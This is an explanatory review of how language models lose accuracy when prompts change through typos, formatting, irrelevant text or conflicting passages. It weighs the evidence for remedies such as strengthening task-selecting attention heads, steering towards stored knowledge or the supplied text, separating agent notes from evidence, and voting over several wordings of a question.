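A model that can do a sum may still get it wrong when the question contains a typo or an extra sentence. Here, a model is *robust* if its answers stay correct when someone changes the wording, format or examples in a prompt, or adds irrelevant text. The distinctions between pointer use, internal state and learned procedures would be useful in practice if they showed why such a change causes an error and how to prevent the error.

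Two models can have the same average accuracy but differ in robustness. Suppose researchers ask two models the same questions in four different wordings, and both get 75% of the answers right. Model A gets the same questions right in every wording. Model B gets each question right in three wordings and wrong in one. Only model B is sensitive to wording, but both would get the same benchmark score.

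Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, separate these cases by splitting the variance of a model's results into two parts:

Var(Y) = variance between questions + average variance within a question

Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The total variance of Y is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 for both models, but it is all between questions for model A and all within questions for model B. A model's *brittleness* is the variance within questions divided by the total variance, which is 0 for model A and 1 for model B.

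### How much small changes matter

Much of the concern about prompt sensitivity goes back to Sclar, Choi and colleagues' *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023). They kept the demonstrations the same and changed only layout details, such as capitalization, spacing and the punctuation after "Answer". They measured the *performance spread*, the difference in accuracy between the best and worst formats. On one task, LLaMA-2-13B had a spread of 76 percentage points. The spread averaged about 10 points across more than 50 tasks and several models, and larger models, more demonstrations and instruction tuning did not eliminate it.

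Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. Researchers often mark an answer by comparing the probabilities of the options or by searching the output for an exact string, and both methods can miss a correct answer in an unexpected form. Scored by probabilities, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across 12 prompt templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model read the answers and judged whether they were correct, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the second method, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation. A range of 1.7 would fit.)

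The paper's check by human markers suggests that some sensitivity to the prompt remains. The markers graded answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks. For 73% of the questions, the answers were all right or all wrong across the 12 prompt templates. For the other 27%, the template affected whether the answer was correct, though these effects nearly cancelled out in the average. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, only 52% of the questions had consistent results. Some of the inconsistency is probably guessing, but it can still affect a user who asks a question only once.

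The Brittlebench study tested newer models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table gives the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, from the most harmful change of each type.

| Model | Typos and other word-level changes | Extra characters around the prompt | Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
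| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Larger models are much more robust to extra characters but only slightly more robust to typos. Taking the most harmful change of each type exaggerates the losses somewhat, because the largest losses are partly due to chance. The paraphrases may have been easy because GPT-4o wrote them and probably tidied the language. Stronger models have since replaced both commercial models, and GPT-5 might have done better with more reasoning.

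Brittleness was about half in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. These are upper limits, because Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once and could not separate the effect of the wording from randomness in the model's output. Combining two changes could lower accuracy much more than either change alone, and some pairs lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-8B by up to about 45%.

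### Matching failures to mechanisms

The mechanisms in the earlier experiments suggest four ways in which a change to the prompt could cause an error.

| What goes wrong | Example | Remedies that researchers have tried |
|---|---|---|
| The model selects the wrong task | After "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", it gives a country instead of a manufacturer | Strengthening the signal for the right task; combining models that are good at different parts of in-context learning |
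| The model trusts the wrong source | It repeats an outdated document although its stored knowledge is correct, or the reverse | Steering towards the text or towards stored knowledge |
| The model loses or confuses information | After many steps, it no longer has the account number it needs for a payment | Keeping notes on progress separate from the original records |
| The model misapplies a procedure | It adds a number that has nothing to do with the question | Longer written reasoning |

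A follow-up question can help show why a model gave a wrong answer. Suppose a problem states that Rina has 12 pencils and buys 5 more, and that her brother has 9, then asks how many Rina has. A model that answers 26 may have lost track of whose pencils are whose, or it may have kept track but still added every number it found. Asking how many pencils the brother has would help distinguish these two explanations. Patching can help too. If inserting the request from a successful prompt repairs the answer, as in Variengien and Winsor's request-patching, the model probably had the information but not the right task.

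Typos don't fit any of the four categories well, although they did the most damage to the larger models in the Brittlebench study. A misspelt word usually splits into different tokens, so the model may fail to recognise the word before it has to select a task or retrieve anything, and the remedies in the table don't address that failure.

### When the wrong task wins

Llama-3.1-8B can be up to four times as accurate at giving antonyms with one prompt as with another that asks for the same thing. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in attention heads. They applied the model's final output step to each head's output separately, to see which words the head made more likely.

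Some heads, called *lexical task heads*, promoted words that describe the task. Head 25 in layer 16, for instance, promoted "cities" both after "The capital city of Japan is" and after a list of countries with their capitals. When the task was to name the maker of a product, it promoted "companies". A head counts as a lexical task head if its top ten words include at least one from a prepared list in at least 10% of the prompts of one style. This standard is lenient, so some heads may qualify by chance.

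On average across 17 simple tasks, 73% of the lexical task heads were the same whether the prompt gave instructions or examples. Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors, by contrast, depend heavily on the format of the prompts they come from. Lexical task heads therefore seem to carry task information that different formats share.

To test whether the heads affect the answer, Yang and colleagues averaged the heads' outputs over prompts that worked, then inserted scaled copies of these averages while the model read a bare prompt such as "Japan:". This recovered between 10% and 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task. Averages from instructions worked about as well as averages from examples, but averages from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect.

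Failed prompts activated fewer of these heads, and more weakly. Replacing the heads' outputs in failed prompts with scaled-up averages from successful ones repaired some of the failed prompts. It also made other heads, which retrieve the answer, promote the correct word more strongly. With ambiguous demonstrations like "Hwasong-6: North Korea", the heads for manufacturers were weaker than usual and the heads for countries were stronger.

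This is good evidence that prompt sensitivity partly comes from weak or mistaken task selection, but weaker evidence of a remedy. The repair experiment used only prompts that had failed, so accuracy started at zero and could only rise. It therefore couldn't test whether the repair preserves correct answers, which a robust method must do. The researcher also has to know the intended task and have successful prompts for computing the averages, and anyone who has a successful prompt could simply use it.

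Strengthening the heads too much ruins the output. When the researchers moderately strengthened the heads for Python, a model that had been writing JavaScript produced Python 90% of the time, but with further strengthening it repeated the word "Python". The study covered 13 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, but its main results are from the 8-billion-parameter Llama and mostly concern tasks with one-word answers. On tasks that combine two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where a park is, activating the heads recovered 12% to 50% of performance.

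Adding demonstrations is a simpler way to strengthen the signal. With more demonstrations, more lexical task heads were active and their outputs were stronger, and in 14 of the 17 tasks at least one of these two measures rose with accuracy. This method doesn't require access to the activations, so it also works with commercial models.

#### Combining recognition and learning

Wang and colleagues found that task recognition and task learning compete during pretraining, so a model may be best at them at different times. Across ten models, the average intensity of this competition had a correlation of −0.714 with final accuracy on in-context learning. Part of this correlation may reflect size, because larger models tended to have less competition and did better in general.

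To get the benefit of both abilities, the researchers took two saved versions of a model from different points in its training. One had done best at task recognition (random labels) and the other at task learning (arbitrary symbols as labels). Each version received its own kind of demonstrations, and the final answer was the label *y* with the highest combined score:

score(y) = w_r · p_r(y | x) + w_l · p_l(y | x)

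Here p_r and p_l are the probabilities from the recognition and learning versions. Each version's weight depends on how far its accuracy is above chance.

Combining the predictions of two versions of Pythia-1B gave an average score of 56.3% on 16 classification datasets, compared with 44.6% for a single Pythia-1B and 52.8% for Pythia-12B. Weighting the two versions' predictions equally gave 56.2%. Averaging their parameters instead gave at most 46.6%.

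This is a large gain in average accuracy, but there is no sign that the combination makes a model less sensitive to its prompt. Wang and colleagues used the same minimal layout throughout, and the variation between random seeds was about the same for the combination (±0.38) as for a single model (±0.33). Combining predictions also tends to help whenever two models make different mistakes. Replacing the chosen versions with random ones lowered accuracy, so the choice did matter, but the main comparison does not include a single model answering two ordinary prompts. The largest model in the combinations had 2.8 billion parameters. The method requires saved versions from pretraining, which users of commercial models don't have.

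### When the wrong source wins

Minder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to find their direction for choosing between the text and stored knowledge. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, found one without fine-tuning. They collected questions that a model answered correctly by itself but incorrectly after a false passage. They then averaged the activations at the last word of the prompt and computed

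**v** = average activation without the passage − average activation with the passage

at the layer where the two averages pointed in the most different directions. Adding a positive multiple of **v** to the activations should favour stored knowledge, and adding a negative multiple should favour the text.

The researchers first tested this on questions with false answers substituted into the text (NQ-Swap). They then applied the same direction to other tasks that require the model to use what it is given. RGB and CRAG provide retrieved documents, LoCoMo-Plus and LongMemEval provide long conversations, and IFEval and FollowBench provide rules for the answer, such as a required length. The table shows scores in percent before and after steering.

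| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap, stored answer | 33.7 → 56.8 | 46.5 → 54.6 | 32.8 → 80.9 | 42.2 → 59.0 |
| NQ-Swap, text's answer | 49.4 → 55.5 | 36.7 → 56.0 | 52.6 → 65.4 | 45.8 → 60.2 |
| RGB | 62.0 → 82.0 | 72.0 → 79.0 | 71.0 → 88.0 | 81.0 → 86.0 |
| CRAG | 23.7 → 25.8 | 27.5 → 30.0 | 26.6 → 27.7 | 27.3 → 28.5 |
| LoCoMo-Plus | 32.7 → 36.7 | 28.2 → 45.4 | 9.2 → 17.2 | 32.7 → 35.9 |
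| LongMemEval | 43.2 → 45.4 | 42.8 → 43.8 | 42.0 → 44.2 | 40.2 → 41.6 |
| IFEval | 33.6 → 35.0 | 34.9 → 36.2 | 29.2 → 30.5 | 25.1 → 29.4 |
| FollowBench | 14.5 → 14.9 | 15.7 → 18.3 | 16.1 → 17.0 | 14.9 → 15.9 |

Every score went up, which is impressive for a direction that came from simple factual conflicts. As a control, Lou and colleagues used directions from random splits of the data, which changed scores by no more than two points. However, random halves of the same data have nearly the same average, so these directions barely altered the activations unless the researchers rescaled the difference. A more demanding control is to contrast prompts with and without an irrelevant passage. That direction also shifted answers, though less than the one from conflicting passages.

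The large gains on RGB mean that the models gave false answers from the documents more often. All 100 of RGB's questions come with passages that support a false answer, and the score counts how often the model gives that answer. Repeating the documents is right if the user wants an answer based on them, but it could be harmful if the user wants the truth. On CRAG, whose web passages are more like ordinary search results, the gains were only 1.1 to 2.5 points.

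The paper's examples of repaired errors come from steering with positive multiples, which are supposed to favour stored knowledge, yet many of the repairs concern information in the prompt. Some of the improvement may therefore have nothing to do with the model relying more on the prompt.

#### Rivals and damage

Lou and colleagues compared their direction with eight other interventions on NQ-Swap and a similar dataset, MacNoise. They tested 16 combinations of model, dataset and goal (restoring the model's stored answers or making it follow the text), and at least one other intervention did better than theirs in at least seven. SpARE, which steers a model using features extracted by an auxiliary network, did better at restoring Llama's stored answers and at making Gemma follow the text. JUICE, which intervenes on attention heads, did better at restoring Qwen's stored answers on MacNoise.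 A method called CSKS scored 57.2% against 55.5% at making Llama follow the text on NQ-Swap, although the paper's table marks the lower figure as the best. CK-PLUG scored higher on LongMemEval with Llama and Qwen.

Steering also caused some errors when there was nothing to correct. On questions that Llama had answered correctly without a conflicting passage, steering towards the text reduced accuracy to between 85.5% and 91.7%, depending on the dataset. Steering towards stored knowledge reduced it to between 80.8% and 98.0%, even though stored knowledge was the only source of the answer.

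Damaged output may account for some of the apparent gains. In a test of different steering strengths on MacNoise, the share of Llama's valid outputs that gave the stored answer rose from 46.7% to 72.4%, but the number of valid outputs fell from 1,047 to 749. If the missing outputs count as failures, the share rose only to about 52%. On CounterFact, another set of false statements, the same count turns a rise from 36.1% to 48.1% into a slight fall. On ParaConflict, a third dataset, almost all outputs remained valid and the gain was real.

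The steering direction controls which source a model uses but contains no information about which source is more reliable, so someone has to decide in advance which one is right.

An instruction can also tell a model which source to use, and it requires no access to the activations. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, instructions to use either the model's own knowledge or only the document changed most models' answers far more than steering did in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, but this is not a direct comparison because the models and questions were different. The latter paper's main tables do not compare instructions with steering. In most of the larger models it tested, steering shifted answers in the expected way on the two factual datasets. The results on documents, conversations and rules come only from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

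### When information is lost or confused

Irrelevant text can cause errors even when it doesn't contradict anything. *Lost in the Noise* tests this with long passages written to match a problem's topic and style without changing its answer. *DAGGER* (2026) added irrelevant statements to mathematical word problems in Bengali. When the prompt included five worked examples, these additions reduced the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B on one set of problems from 53.7% to 13.0%. The most harmful additions were about people or things related to the one in the question, such as the pencils of Rina's brother in a question about Rina. This suggests the models often confused which quantity belonged to whom.

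Models trained to reason at length did better but still lost 14.2 to 19.9 points, and they used about five times as many tokens. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that models reason more briefly about a problem when it is surrounded by other material than when it appears alone. If a model stops checking its steps as a result, it could misapply a procedure even when it tracks every quantity correctly.

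Larger models seem to be less affected by some distractions. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* put irrelevant numbers into 16 worked examples for LLaMA-2 models. On harder problems, only the 7-billion-parameter model clearly got worse as more of the examples contained such numbers.

#### Separating notes from evidence

The problem is more serious for *agents*, systems in which a language model uses software tools to carry out a long task. Every action adds text to the history. Keeping all of it makes the important details harder to find, but a summary may leave out an account number that the agent needs thirty steps later.

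*CarryOn* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by separating two kinds of information. The agent keeps a short note on what it has done, what remains and what to do next. A separate model with 0.6 billion parameters selects passages from the original records for each step. If the task is to pay seven colleagues $20 each, the note contains the plan and the selected records contain the account numbers. The selector can leave out a record at one step and include it at a later one.

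The paper calls the note "state", but it is written text in the prompt, not internal state. It serves a similar purpose to the written reasoning that let models keep a secret word in Hangman. The paper does not examine the agents' activations, so its distinction between notes and evidence is a design principle, not a finding about mechanisms.

They tested the method on 303 tasks involving apps, office documents and customer support, with Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B as agents. The table gives the average success rate over all nine combinations of agent and benchmark.

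| What the agent receives | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Four retrieved interactions and the latest one | 41.1% |
| The five latest interactions | 59.1% |
| The full history | 62.4% |
| A history shortened by SWE-Pruner, the best rival method | 69.0% |
| A note and selected evidence (CarryOn) | 75.7% |

Unlike the other interventions, CarryOn was tested against several simple alternatives, and it did clearly better on average. But in customer support, Claude completed 80% of tasks with LLMLingua-2, a program that compresses the history, and 75% with CarryOn, a difference of two tasks out of 40.

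In the test with Claude on the app tasks, most of the benefit came from the note. Removing it lowered the success rate from 79.8% to 66.1%, a difference of 23 tasks out of 168. Replacing the selector with a rule that keeps the most recent evidence lowered the rate only to 76.2%, a difference of six tasks. Li and colleagues ran each setting once, so the six-task difference could easily be chance. Doubling the note's maximum length from 128 to 256 words and punctuation marks didn't increase the number of completed tasks.

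The method doesn't require anyone to know which record is right, but it needs training on successful runs, with a new selector for each benchmark. Its cost per completed task was about a fifth lower than with the full history on average over all the tests, but 63% higher on the app tasks with Qwen.

CarryOn plausibly helps agents find the relevant details among a lot of irrelevant text, which is one part of robustness. The experiment measured how many tasks the agents completed, but not whether an agent completes the same task when a user words it differently.

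### Simpler remedies

Rewording a prompt takes almost no effort and sometimes works very well, as Reynolds and McDonell found with translation, but it is hard to know in advance which wording to choose. Sclar and colleagues found that formats that suited one model often did not suit another. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined 50 prompts that ask language models to grade answers, and found that neither length, sentence structure, choice of verb nor the role given to the model predicted how well different models agree better than chance. The difficulty of choosing a wording also complicates Hua and colleagues' solution to the scoring problem, because the model that judges the answers has its own prompt. Their results hardly changed when they used a different model as the judge, but that does not test different wordings of the judge's prompt.

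Asking the same question in several wordings and taking the most common answer avoids having to find the best wording. Model B in the opening example gets each question right in three out of four wordings, so a vote over all four would raise its accuracy from 75% to 100%. For model A, a vote would change nothing. In general, a vote helps with questions that a model usually gets right and hurts with those it usually gets wrong. Brittleness therefore roughly indicates how much a vote could help. The method requires one run of the model for every wording.

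Evaluators can apply a similar idea to the answer options. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) scores several phrasings of each option and uses the best-scoring one. This narrowed the gap between English and Spanish scores in large open models, including some with 120 billion parameters. The method makes the measurement less dependent on phrasing but doesn't change the model.

Written reasoning raises accuracy more than it raises robustness. Romanou and colleagues found that typos, missing words and extra spaces lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 2.38 points on average when it reasoned step by step, and by 2.79 points when it did not. They also found that these changes made the reasoning worse, so it could not fully correct for them.

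Fine-tuning can teach a model a mapping that it fails to learn from its prompt, such as the swapped "yes" and "no" labels in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*. Training on many versions of each question might also make a model less sensitive to wording. But each model has to be trained separately, and the instruction-trained models that Sclar and colleagues tested were still sensitive to format even though their training included varied prompts.

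A fair test of any of these interventions would give a model each question in several wordings, with and without irrelevant text, and count both the wrong answers the intervention corrects and the correct answers it makes wrong. It would also compare the result with a plain instruction and with a vote over repeated runs that together use as much compute as the intervention. For example, a test of lexical task heads would show whether strengthening them helps more than adding a few clear demonstrations.
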